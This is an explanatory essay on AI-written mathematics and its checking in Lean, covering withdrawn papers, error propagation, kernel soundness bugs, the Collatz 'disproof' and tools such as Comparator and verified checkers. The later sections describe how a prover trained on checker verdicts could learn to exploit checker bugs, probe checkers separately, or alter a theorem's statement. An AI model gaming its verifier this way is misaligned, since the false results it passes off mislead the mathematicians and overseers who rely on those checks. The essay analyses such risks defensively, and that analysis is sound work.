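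OpenAI also revised 14 other papers, repairing proofs, correcting statements and updating a citation. Some revisions clarified a paper's assumptions and its dependence on other results, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report. In all, the changes affected 17 papers, or 2.4% of the release. That percentage is a poor estimate of the error rate because mathematicians had only begun to read the papers. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs like these are normal in research mathematics.

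Actu Alt Plus found that ten of the 17 papers belong to two of the 372 groups. This fits the idea that errors come in batches, since papers in a group often share methods. It could also mean that someone read those two groups more closely than the rest.

### Other chains in the same release

The risk that a result is wrong depends heavily on whether the results it relies on have a formal proof. One paper from the release, on Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, concludes that no algorithm can tell whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The proof is 62 pages long, and Leech and colleagues note that it relies on two other new results from the release, neither of which anyone had confirmed by 10 October. If each of the three papers had a 5% chance of a fatal flaw, the proof would have a 14% chance of failing. Reading the 62 pages with great care would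 remove only about a third of that risk.

The other result is the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis is that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis only rules out zeros with real part above 7/8, but it does so for a whole family of related functions too. Four other papers in the release cite it. Its written proof is 199 pages long, but there is also a formal proof of a nine-line statement of the result, which someone outside OpenAI has rechecked. A mistake in the written proof would therefore not affect the four papers, provided they use only what is in the formal statement.

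### How much of the release had Lean checked?

The published figures differ, partly because they count different things. On 8 October, Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reported that Lean had checked the main result of 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%. Two days later, the same outlet gave 300 main results, or 42% of the 719 papers left after the three withdrawals. Leech and colleagues also put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%.

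OpenAI had promised to add Lean files as it obtained them, which could explain some of the rise. A likelier explanation is that 162 is really a number of groups, since it would be 44% of the 372 groups, close to the later figure. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of 103 of the groups, puts a Lean badge on a group if the release has a formalisation for it. A group can hold several papers, so the badge doesn't guarantee that Lean has checked all of them. Leech and colleagues also mention 45%, but that is the share of problems solved in an earlier OpenAI announcement.

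In the later count, 419 papers had no formal proof of their main result. OpenAI warns in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". To estimate how far an error could spread, we would need to know how many papers rely on other papers that Lean has not checked, and these figures don't include that. Even where a Lean file exists, its theorem may differ slightly from the one in the paper.

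### Containing an error

To contain an error, one has to know which results depend on it. This is easy in Lean, because a formal proof refers to every theorem it uses and a program can trace those references. For proofs written in prose, someone has to record the dependencies when the loop accepts each result.

Suppose lemma A in a library turns out to be false. B and C cite A, and D cites B. E cites C but also has a second proof that doesn't depend on A, B, C or D. The loop should immediately suspend B, C and D, and keep E with only the second proof. The suspended results may still be true, as the Main Theorem was after Grunwald's theorem failed, and B might need only a weaker form of A.

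An error takes much more work to correct if it is found late. If two new results cite each affected result in every round, and no new result cites more than one of them, the number of affected results triples each round. An error found after one round has affected three results, including the original, but after five rounds it has affected 243. It therefore makes sense to check the most heavily cited results first, and to check them early.

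A stricter policy is to quarantine every result that has no formal proof. Work that builds on those results can still continue. If lemma A is unchecked, the prover can prove "if A, then B", which keeps A as an explicit assumption. If A later turns out to be false, this theorem is still true, but only vacuously, and it can't be used to prove B. If the loop had added A as an axiom instead, the library would now contain a contradiction. Number theorists have proved conditional theorems like this for decades, with the Riemann hypothesis as the assumption.

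OpenAI withdrew the two dependent papers along with the first and attached an explanation of the gap to each. According to 金融界, a spokesperson said the company tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws a paper if it cannot fix it. This is the right response to an error that spreads by citation, but the same model wrote all 722 papers and may have made the same sign mistake in one that cites none of the three. Finding such a paper requires searching for the faulty step itself. The withdrawn argument would also make a good test for an AI judge.

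In a formal library, the kernel can recheck every proof in order, starting from the axioms, and a program can reject any theorem that relies on an axiom outside an approved list. This removes every result that depended on a bad axiom or an unfinished `sorry`, and it takes computer time but no mathematical judgment. To recheck informal proofs, people or models must read them all again, and a model may miss the same errors as before.

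A new proof can also let later work stop relying on a doubtful paper. OpenAI's release included a separate proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. These are hypothetical zeros, very far from where the Riemann hypothesis would put them, that number theorists had tried for decades to rule out. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how mathematicians then posted simpler and simpler versions of the proof, one of them only three pages long. Anyone who needs the result can now cite a proof that a specialist can read in full. But several of the new versions build on a reformulation that Ben Green of Oxford obtained through conversations with OpenAI's Astra model, so they are not independent confirmation, and a step common to all of them could still be wrong. The formal proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a stronger safeguard, because that hypothesis implies the same result.

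Training data is the hardest to clean, because deleting a bad proof does not undo its effect on a model that has already trained on it. The surest remedy is to return to a copy of the model from before the proof entered the data and retrain without it. Retraining should also leave out anything the affected model produced later, unless it has passed an outside check. This is possible only if the loop has saved copies of the model and recorded when each proof arrived. One bad proof among the 241 million that STP generated would hardly justify retraining, but thousands of proofs that use the same false lemma might. A system that learns only from its prompt, like the Conjecturing-Proving Loop, doesn't have this problem, because a proof deleted from the library is absent from the next prompt.

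## What a proof assistant checks, and its record in finding errors

A proof assistant can recheck a whole library because it builds a complete record, called a proof object, of every theorem's proof. The kernel can recheck a theorem using only its statement, its proof object, and the definitions and earlier results that these use.

Lean's kernel follows the rules of type theory, a logical system in which every expression has a type. The number 3, for example, has the type `Nat`, for natural numbers. A statement is also a type, and any expression of that type is a proof of the statement. To check a proof, the kernel works out the proof's type and checks that it matches the statement.

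A proof of "$A$ implies $B$" is then a function that turns any proof of $A$ into a proof of $B$. "$A$ implies $A$" took five lines to prove in Hilbert's style, but here its proof object is `fun a => a`, the function that takes a proof of $A$ and returns it.

### One proof, from text to proof object

If $b$ is $k$ times $a$, and $c$ is $m$ times $b$, then $c$ is $km$ times $a$. The written proof is one line:

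$$c = bm = (ak)m = a(km).$$

In Lean it looks like this:

```lean
theorem chain (a b c k m : Nat) (h : b = a * k) (h' : c = b * m) :
    c = a * (k * m) := by
  rw [h', h, Nat.mul_assoc]
```

`h` and `h'` are names for the two assumptions, and `Nat.mul_assoc` is the library's theorem that $(xy)z = x(yz)$. The last line is a tactic, a command to a program that builds proof objects. It replaces $c$ with $bm$, then $b$ with $ak$, and then moves the brackets. The object that `rw` builds is hard to read, but this one proves the same theorem:

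```lean
Eq.trans h' (Eq.trans (congrArg (fun x : Nat => x * m) h) (Nat.mul_assoc a k m))
```

`congrArg` applies the same operation to both sides of an equation, in this case multiplication by $m$. `Eq.trans` joins $x = y$ and $y = z$ into $x = z$. The kernel works out the type of each part:

| Part of the proof object | Its type |
|---|---|
| `h'` | $c = bm$ |
| `congrArg (fun x : Nat => x * m) h` | $bm = (ak)m$ |
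| `Nat.mul_assoc a k m` | $(ak)m = a(km)$ |
| The inner `Eq.trans` | $bm = a(km)$ |
| The outer `Eq.trans` | $c = a(km)$ |

The last type is the statement of the theorem, so the kernel accepts the proof.

A prover might mistakenly add $k$ and $m$ instead of multiplying them, and try to prove that $c = a(k+m)$. It would need the equation $(ak)m = a(k+m)$, and might cite `Nat.mul_assoc` for it. But the kernel computes that `Nat.mul_assoc a k m` proves $(ak)m = a(km)$, a different equation, and rejects the proof. Citing another theorem would not help, because the equation the prover needs is false when, for example, $a = 2$, $k = 3$ and $m = 5$, which make the left side 30 and the right side 16.

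The kernel also rejects correct arguments that leave out a step. Without the `congrArg` step, `Eq.trans` would have to join an equation that ends in $bm$ to one that starts with $(ak)m$. A reader would fill in the missing step, but the kernel does not. So a rejected proof is not by itself evidence that the statement is false.

### What one still has to trust

The kernel checks a proof object the same way whether a student, a faulty tactic or a language model produced it. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, relied on this in July 2026. His blog post *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (Xena, 2026) describes how an acquaintance sent him a 12-page counterexample, found by OpenAI's model Sol, that answered a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. Lagrange's theorem implies that in an ordinary group with four elements, combining four copies of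 any element gives the identity. Grothendieck had asked whether the same rule holds for group schemes, a generalisation of groups in algebraic geometry.

Buzzard refused to read the 12 pages and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later, Anthropic's model Fable had written one with 1,076 lines. He took less than five minutes to confirm that the statement described a counterexample using only concepts from Mathlib, and that the proof compiled. This convinced him, although he had not followed the argument.

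He still had to trust several things, including the rules of type theory. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates ordinary set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and translates a version of that type theory back into set theory with some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets. Most mathematicians already accept something close to this, so Lean's foundations add little risk.

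Another is the kernel, which can have bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes one that let Lean accept a "disproof" of a famous conjecture. The compiler also has to translate the kernel into machine code correctly, and the hardware has to run it correctly. Running a second checker on another machine gives some protection against all of these faults. Lean's `native_decide` option runs compiled code and accepts its answer without having the kernel repeat the calculation. A proof that uses this option depends more heavily on the compiler, and `#print axioms` shows whether a proof uses it.

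Finally, someone has to check that the axioms are acceptable and that the formal statement means what they think it means.

### Proofs that were hard to referee

Hales announced his proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998, in about 300 pages of text with gigabytes of computer code and data. Twelve referees spent about four years on it. They reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify it, particularly the computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* published it anyway in 2005.

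By then Hales had started a project to formalise the proof, which he and his colleagues finished in 2014 after about 20 work-years. They had found errors in the original and published a list of corrections, but none of the errors invalidated the proof. The formal proof follows a reorganised version of the argument, so it shows that the conjecture is true but not that every page the referees read is correct.

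The main worry about the proof of the four-colour theorem was the computer's part. Nobody could check all the cases by hand, so readers had to trust programs written to check them. In 2005, Gonthier finished a formal proof in the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq. He based it on a simpler proof from the 1990s, which reduces the problem to 633 configurations. He proved in Coq that his case-checking programs were correct and had Coq run them, so readers need to trust only Coq. This work exposed no serious mistake in the theorem's proof.

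Gonthier then led a team that formalised the odd-order theorem, which Walter Feit and John Thompson had proved in a 255-page paper in 1963. The theorem is that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, meaning it can be built up in steps from commutative groups. The team finished in 2012 after six years, and again the theorem held, with only minor corrections to the texts they followed. *odd-order* (2026), a separate project, proved the theorem again in Lean in July 2026. A bug in one system's kernel is now unlikely to undermine the result, because the two kernels are different programs.

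In December 2020, Peter Scholze, a Fields Medallist, asked for help with a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. The argument was so complicated that he couldn't keep all of it in mind, and he feared that few people would check the details. In a project called the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a team led by Johan Commelin formalised the hardest part in about six months and the whole theorem by July 2022.

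The Liquid Tensor Experiment exposed a subtle gap in Scholze's written proof. The proof measured the size of certain objects by taking an infimum, the largest number that is no greater than any of the possible sizes. It did not account for the fact that an infimum need not be one of those sizes. For example, the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have infimum 0, but none of them is 0. The repair needed only very small changes, but Scholze said the gap was exactly the kind of oversight that had worried him, and that an ordinary review would probably have missed it.

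### Gaps and false steps

The projects above set out to settle doubts about well-known proofs. Others have found errors where few people had any doubts.

In 2024, Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández were formalising part of the background to crystalline cohomology, a widely used theory in algebraic geometry. They found that the proof of a basic lemma in a 1965 paper by Norbert Roby was wrong. Experts were confident the theory was sound because mathematicians had used it for decades. Brian Conrad soon pointed to a different proof of the lemma in the literature.

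While formalising results on hyperbolic spaces in Isabelle, Sébastien Gouëzel found a gap in a published proof by Vladimir Shchur. The two published a corrected proof in 2019, which Isabelle has checked. Jeremy Avigad's survey *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023) refers readers to a talk by Gouëzel about formalising his own research.

*A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (Tan, 2026) works through a 2024 paper by Hölzl, Kleine and Stephan on relatives of the abc conjecture in number theory. Tan found many errors and omissions in the 2024 proof and repaired all of them, without help from a language model.

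The largest case is the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith worked on its biggest known gap for seven years and wrote two books on it. According to the mathematics magazine Plus, Aschbacher wrote in 2004 that, as far as he knew, their theorem closed "the last gap in the original proof", though he added "for the moment".

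Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced in October 2026 a complete Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which dozens of AI agents had written in 24 days under human direction. The translation exposed many small mistakes, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing assumptions. It also led to 34 "noteworthy deviations" from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the main steps in the proof. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in a published argument for this theorem and took a different route, as they describe in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Cook (2026) says in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true even though the proof was wrong.

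The rate of one noteworthy problem per 440 pages is rare evidence of how many errors a large body of mathematics contains, but it is hard to apply to other work because it depends on what Axiom considered noteworthy. Specialists had also spent decades checking and repairing this proof, so less closely studied papers may have more errors.

### AI now writes the formal proofs

Until recently, people wrote nearly all large formal proofs. Hales dates the change to 2025 and 2026. In September 2025, the company Math Inc. formalised the prime number theorem with AI, but people had to step in whenever the AI got stuck. By May 2026, a group at Meta had used AI to formalise much of the contents of 26 textbooks. In November, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* (2026) reported a formal version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

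| Formal proof | Year | Written mainly by | Lines of code | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | 2014 | People | 500,000 | 20 work-years |
| Counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture | 2026 | AI | 1.2 million | 3 weeks |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 2026 | AI | 13 million | 11 days |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 2026 | AI | 43.1 million | 24 days |

At the Kepler project's pace of 25,000 lines per work-year, a person would have needed about 47 years to write the code that the Fermat project produced in one day. This comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because its code is often much longer than necessary. Hales mentions an AI-written proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions that editing reduced from about 500,000 lines to 200,000.

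The unit distance proof shows how quickly the scope of such work grew. In May 2026, ChatGPT disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Its argument relied on a deep theorem of number theory whose proof is more than 100 pages long. Within a week, the company Logical Intelligence had formally proved that this theorem implies the counterexample. A month later, an OpenAI researcher had steered Sol to a formal proof of the whole argument, including the theorem, assuming only the axioms.

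### Inside the Fermat project

In June 1993, Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, several mathematicians had been checking the proof for two months when a question from one of them exposed a serious gap. Wiles needed a year to repair it, working partly with his former student Richard Taylor. Careful human referees can find deep errors too, but few papers receive so much attention.

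Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline of how a team of Claude agents formalised a simplified version of the Wiles–Taylor proof in August 2026. People wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally suggested priorities. The agents split the proof into smaller statements and usually checked that each was true before trying to prove it. The final proof uses 29,511 of these statements.

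The agents made mistakes in these checks. On the last morning, one agent approved a false lemma, and another then found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. That evening, an agent discovered that it had approved another false lemma because it had cancelled a factor that cannot be cancelled. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 and 7 both double to 2, so $2x = 2y$ does not imply $x = y$. Less than three hours earlier, an agent had started to make a similar error in different work but had noticed it in time.

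So copies of one model can catch some of each other's errors, but they can also repeat a mistake. The timeline doesn't show how often either happened, since Claude chose most of the excerpts. The kernel would not have accepted a proof of either false lemma, so the reviews mainly saved the agents from wasting time on impossible tasks.

The project also needed to check how the proofs fitted together. The platform checked each proof separately and took the statements it relied on as given. In principle, $A$ could be derived from $B$ and $B$ from $A$, which would leave neither statement proved even though both proofs were valid. When the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, a Claude agent therefore told colleagues that an independent recheck was still necessary. The recheck recompiled all the proofs, looked for extra axioms, and confirmed that the chain of dependencies contained no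 circles. The proof also passed two external checkers.

Buzzard compiled the proof himself and confirmed that it works. He notes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the new argument covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards. An earlier formal proof by other mathematicians covers the smaller odd primes. Combining the two is safe in Lean because the kernel checks that both prove exactly what the final theorem needs.

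### A counterexample to AI-written notes

Buzzard's July 2026 post on Xena describes a case close to the main concern about AI systems that check their own mathematics. He wanted a Lean version of the theory of finite flat group schemes, so he gave some classic papers to Fable and ChatGPT and had them write an exposition together. He read it, then passed it to Logos, whose formalising tool he was about to try at a workshop.

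On the first day of the workshop, the Logos team told Buzzard that one of the claims was false and gave him an explicit counterexample. The notes had described a standard construction incorrectly. Two AI models had produced the error, and Buzzard, an expert in the field, had missed it when reading them. He then corrected the notes.

He was struck that the tool had found a counterexample instead of just failing to formalise the argument. A step can fail to formalise because it is false, because the text omits something, or because the tool is not good enough. A counterexample shows that the claim as written is false. But this is only one case, and the mistake was about known mathematics. A mistake in a new theory might be harder to recognise, because there would be no standard construction to compare it with.

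### Limits of the evidence

Most of the theorems in these projects were already widely believed. Buzzard had been 99.9% sure of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and wrote that the formalisation "tells us essentially nothing" mathematically. Its success shows what AI can formalise, but is weak evidence of how well formalising catches errors. The mistakes in Roby's paper and in the classification of finite simple groups are better evidence. So is the Liquid Tensor Experiment, because Scholze had doubts about his own proof.

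People also tend to report successful projects. Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2022) called Lean's check of Scholze's proof "a big public relations win". A team that gives up on formalising a proof after two years may never write about it, and an outsider could not tell whether the proof was wrong or just too difficult to formalise. This may partly explain why the main theorem survived in every case above. A list of successes can't show how many errors like Kempe's or Voevodsky's remain.

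A formal proof of a theorem does not show that the papers it draws on are correct. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of Anthropic's proof with its sources. Some intermediate results in the Lean proof covered only the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem needs, and others used different definitions from the sources. Asher found no mathematical error in either the Lean proof or the papers. But if an AI system works around a faulty lemma without reporting it, the theorem will still be proved and the published mistake will remain.

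In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support formalising mathematics on a large scale but are "deeply concerned" by calls to do it as quickly as possible. They think a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage.

Finally, very large proofs are hard for outsiders to recheck. When Buzzard first tried to compile the Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory. He recounts in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that Anthropic, which had produced the proof, then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Few mathematicians have such a machine, and even on it, compiling the proof took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib. Smaller proofs don't have this problem. Buzzard could compile the 1,076-line answer to Grothendieck's question on his laptop.

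## When the proof checker itself is wrong

A proof that compiles is only as reliable as the kernel, the program that checked it. A kernel with a soundness bug can accept a proof of a false statement. In July 2026, such a bug led to a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture.

The conjecture concerns a procedure that starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and extensive testing has found no exception.

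### The Collatz "disproof"

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with the help of AI, that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it. A week-old copy of nanoda, the main independent checker for Lean, also accepted it. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in a different programming language from the kernel.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that can never be true. Any statement follows from `False`, so the fault had nothing to do with the Collatz conjecture. Lean's developers submitted a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report and released a corrected version the same day.

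The kernel failed to check one part of a certain complicated kind of definition. nanoda did check that part, but the old copy had an unrelated bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), which announced the fix, explains that Kumar's proof used both bugs. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix had been available for a week, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

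According to de Moura, Kumar believes this timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested instead that both bugs were discovered at about the same time because models had just become good enough to find them. If the model used the report, an out-of-date checker is a poor safeguard, since anyone can look up what it misses.

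A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because Mario Carneiro carried over that part of the kernel's design when he wrote lean4lean. Running it as a second check would not have caught the bug.

### More bugs than anyone had found before

AI-assisted searches in early 2026 had found seven soundness bugs in Rocq and two in nanoda, but none in Lean's official kernel. On 22 July, three days before Kumar's publication, Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug in the kernel that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped them search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity, which found several more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. The notes for the August release, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), list five soundness problems, including Hulin's and Kumar's, and a possible sixth.

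Some of these bugs were already in Lean's kernel when the earlier searches found nothing there, probably because the models were weaker. A search can miss existing bugs, so the counts are a poor way to compare proof assistants. Seven bugs in Rocq and none in Lean could mean that Rocq was less reliable, or only that someone had searched it more thoroughly.

De Moura says that the Collatz bug and the ones Selsam found can be reached only through special code that bypasses Lean's usual checks, so anyone writing an ordinary proof is very unlikely to have triggered them by accident.

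### How much should a kernel do?

De Moura describes the Collatz bug as a programming mistake, "not a hole in Lean's meta-theory". He thinks it would be misguided to restrict the special code that made the bug reachable, as some people suggested, because an attacker has other ways to send the kernel a bad definition. In his view, a kernel has to reject bad input whatever the rest of Lean does. He sees this separation as one of the main advantages of proof objects, which any other checker can also read.

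Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, draws nearly the opposite lesson. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he argues that Lean's kernel does too much. Lean's kernel includes rules for defining new kinds of data, such as lists and trees. In Isabelle, people derived the equivalent tools from a few basic principles. The derivations were laborious, but a mistake in the code for those tools cannot make a false theorem provable, because every step still goes through a simpler kernel.

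Paulson also considers proof objects unnecessary. Since the 1970s, some proof assistants have used a programming language that lets only the kernel's functions create a theorem. The rest of the program can combine theorems but can't forge one, so the proof doesn't need to be stored. He compares storing proof objects for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere in case the first breaks down. In the Collatz case, the second checker failed too. He wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that the main kernel missed.

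The Collatz bug supports Paulson on the first point, since it was in the kind of code he would keep out of a kernel. His second point looks weaker, because two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that nanoda caught every further mistake the OpenAI search had found. Although the search discovered those bugs and nanoda didn't, a second checker is still useful if it rejects proofs that exploit a bug. The two remedies are also compatible, and Lean's developers are now simplifying the kernel as well as adding checkers.

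Hales begins with the logic that the kernel is supposed to follow, and finds reassurance in Werner's translations between type theory and set theory. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) makes the connection more exact. It proves that a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers is provable in Lean's type theory exactly when it is provable in ordinary set theory with infinitely many "inaccessible" cardinals, a kind of very large infinite set. The Collatz conjecture is such a statement, so if Lean's rules refuted it, this extended set theory would refute it too. This is good reason to trust the rules, but the theorem can't show that a particular kernel follows them.

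### Honest mistakes and searches for acceptance

Lean's manual calls a proof attempt honest if it is meant to produce a valid proof, even if the proof or the tactics behind it contain mistakes. It calls code malicious if it is written to mislead the user or exploit a bug. A second checker gives very different amounts of protection in the two cases.

Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one in 10,000 honest but mistaken proofs. If their bugs are unrelated, both will accept only about one in 100 million. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the parts of the logic that confuse one programmer tend to confuse another. Still, the error rates nearly multiply, because the person who made the mistake was not trying to fool the checkers.

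Training a prover on whatever the checker accepts changes this. Say that a fraction $q$ of its attempts use a trick that the checker always accepts, and that a fraction $h$ of its other attempts are valid proofs. If the prover trains until its new attempts resemble the accepted ones, the new fraction $q'$ satisfies

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{1}{h}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

If $h$ is 1%, the odds of the trick rise a hundredfold in each round. A trick that starts in one attempt in a million appears in one in 10,000 after the first round, about one in 100 after the second, half after the third and 99% after the fourth. Harder conjectures make $h$ smaller, so the trick spreads faster. Real training shifts more gradually, but in the same direction.

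A second checker makes it harder to find an invalid proof that passes. If each checker wrongly accepts one attempt in a million, and their bugs are unrelated, both will wrongly accept only one in a trillion. A loop that made 241 million random attempts, the number of proofs STP generated, would have about a 0.02% chance of finding such a proof.

But a capable model doesn't search at random. It may be able to read both checkers' source code and the public reports of their bugs. If the loop also reports which checker rejected a proof, the prover can look for a way past each one separately. That takes about 2 million attempts instead of a trillion, as long as one proof can combine the two tricks. The Collatz "disproof" did combine two bugs in a single proof, but someone built it to get past both checkers, so it isn't evidence that two checkers often fail together on honest mistakes.

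At least one checker should therefore stay out of the training reward. The prover can't learn to satisfy a checker whose verdicts don't affect its reward. If that checker rejects a proof that the others accepted, a person should find out which verdict is wrong before the prover is trained on the proof.

So far, the danger is mostly hypothetical. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He had seen only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. This is reassuring about current agents, though he would not have seen a successful exploit that nobody noticed. Buzzard, on Xena, mentions an argument that Lean's verdicts mean little because its kernel had a bug and AI systems cheat for reward. He thinks the truth is more subtle and recommends a series of tests for AI-written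 code.

### Checking against a fixed statement

A prover can cheat without touching the kernel, for example by changing the theorem's statement or removing the theorem from the file. In a May 2025 discussion among Lean users, Jason Rute pointed out that the absence of kernel errors does not show that the proof exists. Rute (2025) called for a tool that people could safely use on AI-written proofs and proofs submitted for prize money, and wanted any failure of the tool to be treated as seriously as a kernel bug.

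Comparator, which Lean's developers built for a series of AI mathematics competitions, does this job. Lean's *Comparator* describes how it compares a trusted file, which states the theorem and leaves the proof as `sorry`, with the prover's file:

1. It builds each file in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the code can change on the computer.
2. It exports both results as plain data, so that it never has to load the prover's compiled files into its own process.
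3. It checks that the theorem's statement, and every definition that the statement uses, are the same in both.
4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It sends everything in the prover's file through the kernel again.

Comparator stops many tricks but still depends on the sandbox and the kernel. It also assumes that nobody has already compiled the prover's file on the same machine, because that file could have tampered with the trusted one. Of the five soundness problems listed in the notes for the August release, three did not affect Comparator users. The other two, including the Collatz bug, affected users who did not also run another checker such as nanoda. Comparator's public website now runs nanoda by default.

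Some questions also leave a definition for the prover to supply. For example, a person might ask for a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, expecting the answer "true" or "false". The prover can answer with the Riemann hypothesis itself, and Comparator will accept the proof because every statement is equivalent to itself. Comparator's documentation therefore requires an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever the prover supplies a definition.

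### Several kernels and a public test

Lean can now recheck a project with a single command that runs the official kernel and four others: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The command also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted, whereas the ordinary version might give a wrong answer.

The five kernels are not all independent, since lean4lean follows the official kernel closely and con-ron is a translation of con-leche. Very large proofs are also a problem. De Moura writes that the current method does not scale to projects of the size AI now produces, such as one with more than 50 million lines. Some people are proposing libraries of over a billion lines. Without better tools, the largest proofs, which people are least able to read, could also be the hardest to recheck.

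The Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of tests, compares the checkers with one another. Breitner counted 36 of them in December. Some tests are valid proofs that a checker should accept, including all of Mathlib, and others are invalid proofs that it should reject. Lean's *Checker "kiota"* reports that kiota, which its author wrote from scratch, accepted 147 of 150 valid tests and rejected 95 of 97 invalid ones. It gave no verdict on the other five. The Arena does not require a particular answer on another 30 tests, which cover borderline cases where checkers may reasonably differ.

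Both kinds of test are necessary, because a program that rejected everything would pass all the invalid ones. After the Collatz case, Lean's developers added the exploit to the Arena, so a new checker with the same bug would now fail. But most invalid tests come from mistakes that someone has already found or thought of, and a prover searching for any proof the checker will accept would be looking for a new mistake.

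### Checkers with a proof of their own

The strongest defence is a checker that has been mathematically proved never to accept a false theorem. Paulson calls Candle, a verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light, the "ultimate" choice for anyone whose main concern is soundness. The proof of Candle's soundness covers the machine code that runs, so a bug in an ordinary compiler can't undermine it. However, Candle checks proofs in HOL Light's logic, so it can't directly recheck a library written in Lean.

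Lean had no finished verified checker in July. Carneiro had been working for years on a proof that lean4lean is correct, but the proof did not yet cover the part with the bug. De Moura says finishing the proof would have exposed the bug.

Breitner first tried something less ambitious. On 30 July, he asked Claude to write a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. Such a checker could still have bugs, but every proof it accepted would come with its own evidence. After a few weeks, it could handle a large part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use, so he abandoned it.

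His next checker, con-leche, has a single proof that covers everything it accepts, so it does not need to justify each step separately. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under his close supervision. The proof shows that if con-leche accepts a library, that library has a model in set theory, meaning a collection of sets that makes all its theorems true. No contradiction can have such a model, so con-leche can't accept a proof of `False`, provided that set theory is consistent. It is also fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. When Alpöge published the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, people rushed to check it with con-leche.

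The official kernel checked con-leche's own proof, so trusting con-leche still requires some trust in that kernel. A bug in the kernel would matter only if con-leche's proof depended on it, which is much less likely than a bug somewhere in an unverified checker.

Bugs in the software that a checker runs on are a more practical concern. con-leche is written in Lean and relies on Lean's compiler and runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. In April, an automated search described in kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* found a memory bug in that runtime. In September, the security company Trail of Bits showed Lean's editor displaying check marks beside a nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces the fault to a function outside the kernel that extracts part of a piece of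 text. Trail of Bits found the fault with GPT-5.6 while testing a new way to review code.

This is why Breitner made con-ron, a translation of con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler and runtime. Breitner used AI to write the translation and then to prove that it follows the same checking method. A proof accepted by both checkers would be wrong only if both sets of underlying software failed on it, or if the theory behind con-leche were wrong. An honest mistake seems very unlikely to pass both. A prover could still search for a pair of faults to exploit, but it would have far fewer options than were available for the Collatz proof.

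### A bet on the next false proof

Two programmers have bet $256 on whether people will fail to spot a false AI-written proof quickly. The one who thinks they will wins if, within a year of the announcement, someone publishes such a proof in Lean and all of the following happen:

- The proof passes Comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers examine it and discuss it on Lean's public forum.
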